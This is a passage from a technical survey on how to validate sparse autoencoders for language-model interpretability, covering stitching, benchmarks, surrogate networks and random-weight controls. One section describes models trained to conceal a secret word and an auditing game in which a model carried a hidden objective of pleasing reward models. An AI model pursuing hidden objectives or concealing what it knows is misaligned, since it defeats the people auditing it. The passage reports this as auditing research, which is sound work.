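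Leask and colleagues check whether an SAE is complete by stitching, which means moving latents from one SAE to another. A researcher can add one latent from a large SAE to a small one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the small SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call this kind a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the small SAE.

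They tried this on SAEs for GPT-2 small with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and on two from Gemma Scope. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the larger SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, adding latents that scored below 0.7 mostly reduced the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure". The smallest SAE's error was 22% higher on inputs where this latent fires than on other inputs. For the SAE that has the latent, the error was 13% higher.

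A latent missing from a small dictionary may still be real. Its absence is evidence against it only if the dictionary was large enough to include it.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that the larger SAE was combining features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one per colour and one per shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one per combination, with only one active at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty even though colour and shape are independent and neither is a parent of the other.

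Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and represented each of 49,152 GPT-2 directions with about four of them. An "Albert Einstein" latent broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled latents from an SAE similar in size to the meta-SAE but trained directly on the network's activations.

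This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs can be broken down further, but it doesn't show that they are false. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the list of parts may leave out much of what makes up "Einstein". The merged latent in the absorption example would also break down into parent and child, but it still fires on exactly the inputs that contain the child. So a latent can fire exactly when a feature is present even if its direction doesn't match the feature's.

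Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. Their SAEs of different sizes did learn different features, but L0 stayed between 35 and 44 in all eight GPT-2 SAEs while the number of latents grew 128-fold. Some latents in the larger SAEs may therefore combine several features because the sparsity limit was too tight. Repeating the comparison with a higher L0 would show how much of the combining the limit caused.

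### Levels of detail or distortion

SAEs of different sizes can disagree and both be accurate, because they may describe the same thing at different levels of detail. For example, a small SAE could have one latent for words starting with L, while a large one has separate latents for "l" and "L". This explanation holds for some latents, and there are ways to find out which.

| Check on a general latent | If it is an accurate, coarser description | If it is distorted |
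|---|---|---|
| Compare its firing with labelled examples | It fires on every kind of case | It skips cases that narrower latents cover |
| Test the network on any cases it skips | The network treats them differently too | The network treats them like the rest |
| Raise L0 and keep the dictionary size | The latent stays much the same | Gaps close, or the direction shifts |
| Train a much larger dictionary | A matching latent remains beside the narrower ones | No latent matches it, or the match has a different meaning |

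The "starts with S" latent fails the first two checks. "Words starting with S, except *short*" doesn't describe anything the network was doing at any level of detail.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ran a large test of the last check in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from one fixed list, and prove that, with suitable sparsity and well-behaved data, larger SAEs should recover more of the list, starting with the most common features. A larger SAE should therefore still contain what a small one found. A general latent that disappears as the dictionary grows should return once there are enough latents for the parent feature and all its children.

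Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in each of the five larger ones, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions would essentially never be that similar, but this threshold would also match a parent latent with a merged one. Their second measure, a correlation of at least 0.7 between firing strengths, would reject that match in the earlier numerical example, where the correlation is only 0.46. By this measure, 60% of latents persisted in one model and 66% in the other. It would still accept a parent latent with a gap, which has a correlation of 0.84.

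Peng and colleagues examined such gaps more directly in nested features by following the latent for words starting with "a" as the dictionary grew. With 512 latents, it fired on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, it still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of the other three groups, which now had their own latents. With 131,072, it fired on at least 93% of every group, and the narrower latents remained.

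They also let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents per input as the largest ones, and the dip disappeared. This is the same kind of evidence as researchers got by adding osmium tetroxide to cells before freezing them. The gaps appeared or disappeared depending on the number of active latents allowed, while the model stayed the same, so they were artifacts. The general latent was present at both ends of the range, so it was probably not an artifact.

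This seems to conflict with the finding in *A is for Absorption* that wider SAEs absorb more. The results may differ because the two studies covered different ranges of dictionary size and sparsity. *A is for Absorption* mostly compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, many with a low L0, whereas Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. A hard limit on the number of active latents also stops rewarding merging once it is high enough for the true dictionary to reconstruct everything, but an L1 penalty rewards merging at any width. Peng and colleagues didn't test SAEs trained on a language model's internal layers, so it isn't yet clear whether the general latents would return there.

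Even in their embedding models, a broad latent could combine largely unrelated things. One of the 4,096 latents in a smaller SAE fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the robots in the *Transformers* franchise. The largest SAE had separate latents for these. "Transform" would be a plausible label for the broad latent, but its cases share little besides the word.

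## Calibration on trained networks with known structure

An SAE that recovers planted features from synthetic activations may still fail on a language model, because no network produced the synthetic activations. Its success is a reason to trust it only to the extent that the synthetic activations resemble real ones. Philosophers of science have debated a general version of this problem since the 1980s.

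### The experimenters' regress

The general problem is Harry Collins's experimenters' regress, in which scientists can't tell whether an instrument works without already knowing the right result. Collins concluded that evidence alone can't settle disputes over instruments, and that scientists end them by negotiation, influenced partly by careers and other interests.

*Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (Boyd 2021) describes an early dispute over whether an instrument was working. In the 1660s Christiaan Huygens found that water purged of air stayed up in its tube even after he had pumped the air out of the surrounding chamber. Huygens thought this showed that his pump was good, but Robert Boyle, whose theory couldn't explain the effect, thought it showed that the pump leaked. Boyle later saw the effect in London but still objected that there was no gauge to show how much air remained.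 A gauge would have let both men judge the pump without first agreeing on what the water should do.

Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves. The physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but six other experiments found nothing. Weber's critics had tested their detectors with a surrogate signal, acoustic pulses of known energy, and had detected the pulses, which Weber's method of analysis could not do. Collins argues that a surrogate gives no independent reason to trust a detector. Franklin disagrees in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and he seems to be right, because the critics knew the energy of the pulses without relying on the detector. Boyd agrees that calibration on a different signal need not be circular, though it rests on earlier procedures and on tentative assumptions that later results may overturn.

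This reply works only if the surrogate resembles the unknown signal in the ways that affect the instrument. An acoustic pulse can stand in for a gravitational wave if both affect the detector in the same way. Weber's critics saw that the resemblance could fail if real pulses lasted longer than expected, so they also searched for long pulses and reanalysed their own data by Weber's preferred method, but still found nothing.

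Judging an SAE by whether it finds the network's features is circular, because those features are defined as whatever a good SAE finds. Planted features avoid this circularity because experimenters know them without using an SAE. They don't need the same subject matter as the network's own features, but they should resemble them in how many there are, how often they occur and with which others, how much their directions overlap, and whether they are single directions, all of which are unknown for language models.

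A trained network whose structure is partly known is a better surrogate, because training, rather than the experimenter, arranged its activations. But the right answer is less certain, because experimenters may know what information the network needs but not how it represents that information.

### Chess and Othello

Board games were an early choice. Researchers train a small language model on written records of games, from which they can work out the exact position after every move. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used such models of chess and Othello in 2024 to test SAEs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes their two measures. Board reconstruction measures how well one can rebuild the position from the latents, and coverage measures how well the latents match a list of predefined board features, such as a knight on a certain square.

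A 2024 research report, cited in *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), found SAE latents for only 9 of 180 board features in the Othello network OthelloGPT. Either the SAE missed features that the network has, or the network represents the board in other terms. For example, it might record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black. An SAE that found this feature would fail a test for black discs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, raise this concern about tests based on concepts that are meaningful to people.

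The board-game measures also showed little difference between SAE designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* compared five designs on the chess model and found no significant differences when L0 was at most 150. Above that, Matryoshka SAEs did somewhat worse, possibly because the model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents is already a large number. On Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, however, TopK recovered nearly everything and BatchTopK almost nothing. At least one of these tests must poorly predict how SAE designs compare on language models.

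Researchers still use board concepts to check SAEs for chess networks. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained SAEs on Maia-2, a chess model, and tracked their progress on 93 labelled concepts. Each concept's score was the probability that its best latent is more active on a random position with the concept than on one without it. With 16,384 latents to choose from in the final dictionaries, some of the best matches could be due to chance.

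### Formal languages

Experimenters who train a network on a formal language know its grammar, so they know what the network must track to produce valid text. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, used three such languages: nested brackets, arithmetic with the operator written first, and a simple fragment of English. In the arithmetic language, a network must track how many expressions are still missing. The count starts at one, rises by one for each operator that takes two inputs, and falls by one for each number, so it is two after "+ × 3".

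Menon and colleagues trained a small two-block transformer on each language, and more than 99% of the networks' output was valid. They then trained SAEs with between 128 and 1,024 latents on the output of the first block. The TopK SAEs recovered many of the features expected from the grammars. For arithmetic, one latent fired exactly when one expression was missing; for brackets, one fired only when nesting exceeded a certain depth; and for English, there were latents for each part of speech. SAEs with an L1 penalty consistently failed to produce interpretable latents.

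The results were very sensitive to preprocessing. Menon and colleagues replaced the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and counted how often the output was still valid. The table gives their averages for TopK SAEs over several dictionary sizes and values of k.

| What they normalised | Brackets | Arithmetic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 99.9% | 92% |
| Inputs only | 50% | 99.8% | 81% |
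| Inputs and latent directions | 3% | 69% | 50% |
| Inputs and reconstructions | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% |

The most important test was whether the latents affected the output. Menon and colleagues took the latent that fired when one expression was missing and fixed it at its maximum, at zero, or at the negative of its maximum. If the network used this latent's direction to keep count, a high value should have made it stop after one more expression. In the four prompts they show, which needed one, two, four and eight more expressions, the network supplied the right number every time. Similar changes to the latent for adjectives had no visible effect on how many adjectives the network produced.

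The network must keep count somehow, or its output would not be valid. The latent therefore tracked something real, but later computation didn't depend on it in the expected way. The network may also store the count along other directions, or the second block may recompute it from the earlier tokens, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these. Tests on purely synthetic activations can't reveal this kind of failure, because no later layers use the activations. Menon and colleagues also tried adding a term to the SAE's loss that rewards causal effects, which in preliminary tests often produced latents that were both interpretable and effective.

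### A language task with a known circuit

Makelov and colleagues tested SAEs on real English and an ordinary language model, GPT-2 small. They chose a task that Wang and colleagues had studied in detail in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had traced which of the model's attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) do this, and showed that three attributes matter: the name of the recipient, the name of the giver, and which of the two comes first.

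Makelov and colleagues used these attributes to build a supervised dictionary, with one direction for each possible value. The direction for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where that is true, minus the average activation on all prompts. Adding three such directions to the overall average approximates the activation for any prompt. This dictionary shows what a set of directions can achieve on the task, so it gives a standard for judging SAEs. They ran three tests:

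1. They replaced the activations with reconstructions and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name. They also deleted the reconstructed part and checked that the preference fell.
2. They edited one attribute, for example by subtracting the direction for Mary and adding the one for another name. An edit succeeded if the model then made the same prediction as it did with the activation from a prompt that really contained the new name.
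3. They compared when each latent fired with descriptions such as "the recipient is Mary", using the F1 score.

For an SAE, the most comparable edit removes one latent and adds one. An SAE could pass this test trivially if it had a separate latent for every combination of two names and their order, because swapping one latent would overwrite the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much the removed latent had contributed to the reconstruction.

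SAEs trained only on sentences from this task did well on the first test. On the second, SAEs with the original L1 design did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but TopK SAEs came close to it. They did best when the researchers could use whichever latents suited each edit, rather than only those whose firing best matched the attribute. An SAE with its directions frozen at their starting values did much worse, so training the directions helped.

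SAEs trained on general web text, as SAEs usually are, did poorly on both tests, though many of their latents had clear interpretations, with F1 scores above 0.8. As with the formal languages, latents that fired at the right times didn't necessarily give control over the model.

The good TopK result also depended on prior knowledge of the task. Makelov and colleagues allowed three active latents per activation because they knew three attributes mattered, and they trained on text in which little else varied. Their result for editing with web-text SAEs is for the L1 design, so it doesn't show how well a TopK SAE trained on general text would do. It would be unsafe to assume that such an SAE would match the specialised one.

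### Secrets and quirks trained into language models

Researchers can also train something known into an existing language model and see whether an SAE helps find it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues did this with secret words, training "Taboo" models to give hints about a word without revealing it. In training conversations for the word "gold", shown in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the model mentions Olympic victory and wedding rings but refuses when the user demands the word.

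To score their SAE method, Cywiński and colleagues first picked by hand the latents that best matched each secret word. Usually there was one clear match, but "dance" had several. This is encouraging, though the people choosing the latents knew the words. The secrets were also ordinary words such as "flame", "green" and "wave", which the model surely represented before it was trained to conceal them. The test therefore measures whether a latent for a familiar word fires when the model conceals that word, not whether an SAE can discover a feature that training has newly created.

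A blind test avoids the first problem. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Training had given a model a hidden objective, to please the reward models used to grade AI outputs, and teams tried to find it. They succeeded by inspecting which SAE latents were active, although SAEs were only one of several techniques in the game.

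Szablewski and colleagues got much weaker results in their own SAE test. They used several methods to train small models to favour Italian food when discussing food, or to mention submarines when discussing military matters. They tested SAEs on 12 versions of Google's Gemma 3 1B. They used an SAE from Gemma Scope 2 to find up to 150 latents whose activity had risen most compared with the original model. A language model then judged how many of these latents had labels related to the trained quirk.

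They also estimated how high this score could be by chance, by applying the submarine judge to the Italian-food models and the Italian-food judge to the submarine models. On 50 prompts unrelated to either quirk, only one of the 12 models scored above the resulting threshold (0.062 against 0.057). The threshold was meant to let through 5% of chance results. If the 12 scores were independent, at least one would pass by chance 46% of the time, so this is essentially a negative result.

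The SAE did better on prompts about the subject that triggers the quirk. On these prompts, all five submarine models passed on both measures, but only one Italian-food model passed, and only on one measure. To use this method, an auditor would need to know the triggering subject already.

These failures don't show that the SAE's latents are artifacts. The SAE was trained on the original model, so it could not have learned a latent for any direction that the quirk training created. A relevant latent may also have had a bad label. Some quirks were weak; one Italian-food model showed its preference in only 14% of its answers to food prompts. The test covered one SAE at one layer of a very small model.

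In the same study, the success of other methods depended heavily on how a behaviour was planted. Szablewski and colleagues matched models for how often they showed a quirk, then tried to identify it with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracle was correct 41% of the time for models trained directly on the quirk, but only 16% of the time for models that had learned it from those models' outputs. Quirks that the researchers added to the model's original training data were also usually among the hardest to find. A behaviour added through brief extra training may therefore be easier to find than one that a model acquires naturally, and an SAE that finds the first kind may miss the second.

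### Which benchmark scores track quality

Benchmark scores lead to the same regress, because a score is useful only if good SAEs get high scores, and researchers use the scores to decide which SAEs are good. In the May 2026 study that tested benchmarks on planted features, Chanin also ran two checks on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. He repeated each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, and tracked the scores of other SAEs as they trained.

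The table gives some of the results. The smallest reliable difference is the smallest gap between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that is unlikely to be noise. The last column gives the rank correlation with MCC among the 35 SAEs trained on planted features. For spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, the number is how many latents the test deletes.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with MCC |
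|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| Sparse probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 | Not tested separately |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Needs real text |
| RAVEL, separation of attributes | 0.706 | 0.004 | Needs a real model |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
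| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |

RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact the model gives about something, such as a city's country, without altering others.

The correlation of +0.60 for targeted probe perturbation is weaker evidence for the test than it seems. Chanin also ran the test on rarer planted features, which the SAEs had too few latents to represent, and the correlation was +0.71. A good test should not give SAEs credit for features they don't represent. Chanin suspects that the score partly measures how SAEs mix features together.

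The choice of surrogate matters for benchmarks too. When Chanin varied the synthetic data in reasonable ways, the correlation for the spurious correlation removal benchmark at its usual setting ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. The benchmark would have looked excellent if he had tried only the most favourable version of the data.

When 500 latents were deleted, scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell over the course of training. With the usual 10 deleted, spurious correlation removal scores still fell for two of the four SAEs. Chanin treats a falling score as a sign that the test is bad. This assumes that training improves an SAE, which is not always true, since the loss can reward absorption. But it would be strange if an SAE got steadily worse overall as it trained, and both tests had already done badly on planted features. Chanin recommends using neither.

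Chanin considers the 113-dataset version of sparse probing the most reliable test, but it still had trouble separating similar SAEs. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and calculated 34 scores for them. Only seven scores showed differences between variants that he could confidently distinguish from chance: four measures of reconstruction, 113-dataset sparse probing with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's separation score. On several of the remaining scores, the best variant was different for each seed. A small improvement on one of these benchmarks from a single training run is therefore little reason to trust one SAE's latents over another's.

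## Null controls with random networks and random dictionaries

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells this story and gives a similar example using a language model with random weights. Some components of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations beat chance.

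A score is evidence for a real feature only to the extent that it differs from the score a latent would get if the network had learned no such feature. Suppose 60% of the latents from a trained network score above 0.8 on some test, and so do 50% of the latents from a random network. If a latent scores above 0.8, the odds that it reflects something learned then rise by a factor of only 60/50, or 1.2. If 5% of the random network's latents scored that high, the factor would be 12.

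The control has to suit the claim. Randomising all the weights removes everything the network learned, while randomising one block of layers removes only what that block learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends rotating the activations at random, which is a good control for claims about single neurons. It would be useless for an SAE, because training on the rotated activations could produce a rotated version of the same dictionary, with essentially the same latents.

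### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- Re-randomised, including embeddings: random numbers replaced every weight, with the same mean and variance as in the original weight matrix.
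- Re-randomised, excluding embeddings: the model kept its trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the input) and its output weights, and everything else was random.
- Step 0: the model had the weights it started with before training.
- Noise control: the model kept its trained weights, but each token received a new random vector every time it occurred, so the model couldn't tell which token it was reading.

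They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 latents from each. They scored the automatic explanations with fuzzing, a test in which a language model sees passages with some tokens highlighted and judges from the explanation whether the latent fires on those tokens. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a correct example above an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

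For Pythia-6.9b, the results for the trained model and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Detection, a related test in which the model judges whole passages, gave similar results. The trained and random models were also closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise control. The interpretability gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models, which fits the earlier result of Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

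More training data didn't change the outcome. In one variation on Pythia-1b, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse than the usual ones but had similar interpretability scores. The average score therefore doesn't reflect large differences between SAEs or between networks.

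The latents themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's firing was spread across tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random models it was usually lower and did not rise, because many latents fired on only one or a few tokens.

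One latent from an untrained (step-0) model fired on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Its explanation began with "nouns denoting people who train others", which doesn't fit the shoes. A latent from the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

Token entropy and interpretability scores distinguish the trained network from the random ones better when considered together for each latent than when either is averaged. In the random models, latents that fired on a wider range of tokens generally had worse explanations, but some latents in the trained model fired on many tokens and still had explanations that predicted their firing well. Such a latent is much better evidence of learning than a high interpretability score alone.

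The paper's conclusion changed between versions. The first, posted in January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The ICLR 2026 version has a title about the metrics instead. It recommends treating the usual scores as "useful but insufficient proxies" and says the result doesn't imply that SAEs on trained models fail to find meaningful features. The entropy results support this narrower conclusion, since they show that SAEs found different things in trained and random networks.

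### How sparse structure survives random weights

Text is sparse before any network processes it. Each position holds one token out of tens of thousands, and most topics are absent from most passages. Suppose that an input x is a sum of a few directions with strengths:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

If a layer multiplies x by any matrix W, random or trained, the result is

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + … + zₙ(Wdₙ)

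Only the directions have changed, so the output can be described just as sparsely with the same strengths. An SAE could find a latent for "papers" in the output because "papers" was in the input.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. To test their effect, Heap and colleagues planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed the data through a small random network with a ReLU. They did the same with random noise. Before the network, SAEs described the planted data much more sparsely than the noise for the same explained variance. After it, the difference was much smaller because the noise had become easier to describe sparsely. A random network may therefore create apparent sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in a full language model.

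In chess, by contrast, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that concepts in language are. Another likely reason is that no single move in the game record identifies a fork, so a network has to compute the position first. The random-network control is therefore hardest to pass for latents tied to particular words, which a random network can easily imitate.

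### Structure in the data and variables in the network

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq has argued that SAEs may describe the data rather than the network's own variables, even when the network is trained. For example, a network that draws animals on request might have early layers that turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and later layers that draw from those numbers alone. An SAE trained on the later layers might well find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each animal is a recurring combination of the fifty numbers. But the later layers have no variable for giraffes. Given suitable values of the fifty numbers, they could draw a unicorn even if the training data had none.

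*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, develops this by distinguishing features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations explain the statistics of one layer, while features of the model are the variables its computations use. Two of the post's examples show what a random-network control can and can't detect.

In the first, a network computes a function of two numbers, x and y. Every pair in the dataset happens to lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the numbers as unrelated. An SAE would learn latents that represent the curve. A random network would probably preserve the curve too, so the control would show that these latents reflect a regularity of the data.

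In the second example, a network uses ten neurons to approximate x². The next layer reads only one direction in the ten-dimensional space, so everything in the other nine is a by-product. An SAE's training doesn't identify which direction matters. The random-network control might not help, because the by-products depend on learned weights and a random network wouldn't have the same ones. A latent can therefore differ from anything in a random network and still play no part in later computation.

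The animal example is less worrying for language models. The imagined network does only one thing, so the SAE has room for a latent for every animal. A language model handles a huge range of subjects, so an SAE with a limited dictionary may do better with fifty latents for the general properties of animals than with a thousand for individual species. Training a network to predict text also favors the network forming its own variables for the regularities that help prediction. These points make the problem less likely to be universal, but they don't show how common it is.

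### The explanation pipeline's share of the blame

Some interpretability researchers replied to the first version of the random-network study that its results were valid but partly due to the automatic explanation pipeline. A latent that fires on a single token is the easiest kind to explain, since "fires on *papers*" predicts its behaviour almost perfectly. An average score weights this latent the same as one that tracks an abstract idea across many different words. The entropy results strongly support this reply.

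The scores for individual latents are also unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored sets of about 250 latents from SAEs on two language models, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They then calculated the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between latents. This share is 1 if every latent keeps its score and near 0 if the scores are mostly noise.

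| What changed | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.24 and 0.27 | 0.82 and 0.93 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.30 and 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.85 |
| Random choice of example passages | 0.35 and 0.16 | 0.18 and 0.07 |

The two numbers in each cell are for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Fuzzing did badly even when only the wording changed. Detection did acceptably with rewording but badly with a new choice of passages. Its ten highest-ranked latents for one choice of passages overlapped with the top ten for another about as much as expected by chance.

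This noise doesn't explain away Heap and colleagues' finding. They compared averages over many latents, in which much of the noise cancels out, and van der Ben and colleagues found that averages were fairly stable. Detection, the steadier test, also did not clearly separate trained from random networks. The noise is a bigger problem when judging a single latent, because a latent that scores 0.9 in one run could score much lower with different passages.

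### SAEs with random parts

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. This tests whether a score depends on what the SAE learned. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted variants:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder trains freely.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder again trains freely.
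- Frozen encoder: the patterns that determine when each latent fires stay random, while the thresholds and the directions in the decoder train.

The table gives average results over three seeds for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The probing classifiers use the one or five most useful latents, and the editing score comes from the RAVEL benchmark.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
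|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| BatchTopK, frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| BatchTopK, frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| JumpReLU, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| JumpReLU, soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
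| JumpReLU, frozen decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU, frozen encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.747 | 0.623 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results as near-ties: 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The first and third comparisons use the soft-frozen decoder, while the second uses the frozen decoder. No single variant came close on every measure, and the fully frozen ones scored clearly lower on explained variance and editing.

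Even the frozen decoder is not completely random, because its starting directions in this table follow the overall spread of the real activations. When the directions were instead spread evenly over all dimensions, explained variance for BatchTopK fell from 0.570 to 0.430.

The raw editing scores understate the loss from freezing. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. In the table, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.22 above 0.5, compared with 0.14 for the frozen encoder and only 0.05 for the frozen decoder.

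This also affects the results from other layers. On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing. The frozen variants scored almost as high, but so would an SAE that did nothing. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether frozen SAEs are as good as trained ones.

The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons across the three layers for explained variance, but in only 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence of equal performance.

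Probing with one latent separates the SAEs poorly, at least when only the directions are frozen, because the classifier uses the strengths of the latents, and these come from an encoder that was still trained. Korznikov and colleagues add that, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

Automated interpretability scores also depend on when a latent fires, not on its direction. For BatchTopK, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. So scores fall a lot when the firing patterns are random, but a high score can't show that a latent's direction is right.

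### How random a soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen variant is behind most of the near-ties, so it matters whether it is really a random baseline. Let s be a latent's starting direction and t any direction perpendicular to it. The latent can move to

d = 0.8s + 0.6t

This vector has length one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the start, which the rule allows, and 0.6 with t. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore be about 30 times as similar to a chosen direction as a random direction typically is.

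The SAE can do slightly better by using whichever latent starts closest to the target. Among 73,728 random starts, the closest typically has a similarity of about 0.09, and moving that latent as far as the rule allows raises its similarity to 0.67.

A group of latents can match a target direction even more closely than a single latent can. If ten latents each partly align with the target and fire together with equal strength, their components along the target add up while their random components mostly cancel, so their sum has a similarity of about 0.92 with the target. This may explain why the editing score barely drops, since the test can change many latents at once.

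Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature's direction being within reach of any soft-frozen latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the latents can't align with real features beyond chance. But the calculation only covers exact matches, and the latents can align substantially with a feature without matching it exactly.

They also tightened the limit for the BatchTopK SAE. The table adds the highest similarity each limit allows with a perpendicular direction. The last row is the frozen decoder with evenly spread random directions, like those of the soft-frozen SAEs.

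| Required similarity to start | Reachable similarity | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Removing the last bit of movement lowers explained variance by 0.26 and the editing score by 0.12, more than all the earlier restrictions combined. The small movements evidently mattered a lot, so the soft-frozen SAE learned something important about the activations.

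The objection is only a partial defense of the tests. A single soft-frozen latent can't reach the similarity of 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues required for recovery in their synthetic experiments unless it started near the feature, which is unlikely. Yet the SAE gets full marks on editing. A good editing score is therefore evidence that the dictionary as a whole learned something, but not that any one latent's direction is accurate.

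Ordinary SAEs may have a similar problem. Korznikov and colleagues found that one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. They don't report how far the directions had moved by the end. Anyone who has saved an SAE's starting weights can compare a latent's final direction with its initial one. If the two are still very similar, much of the final direction comes from the random seed.

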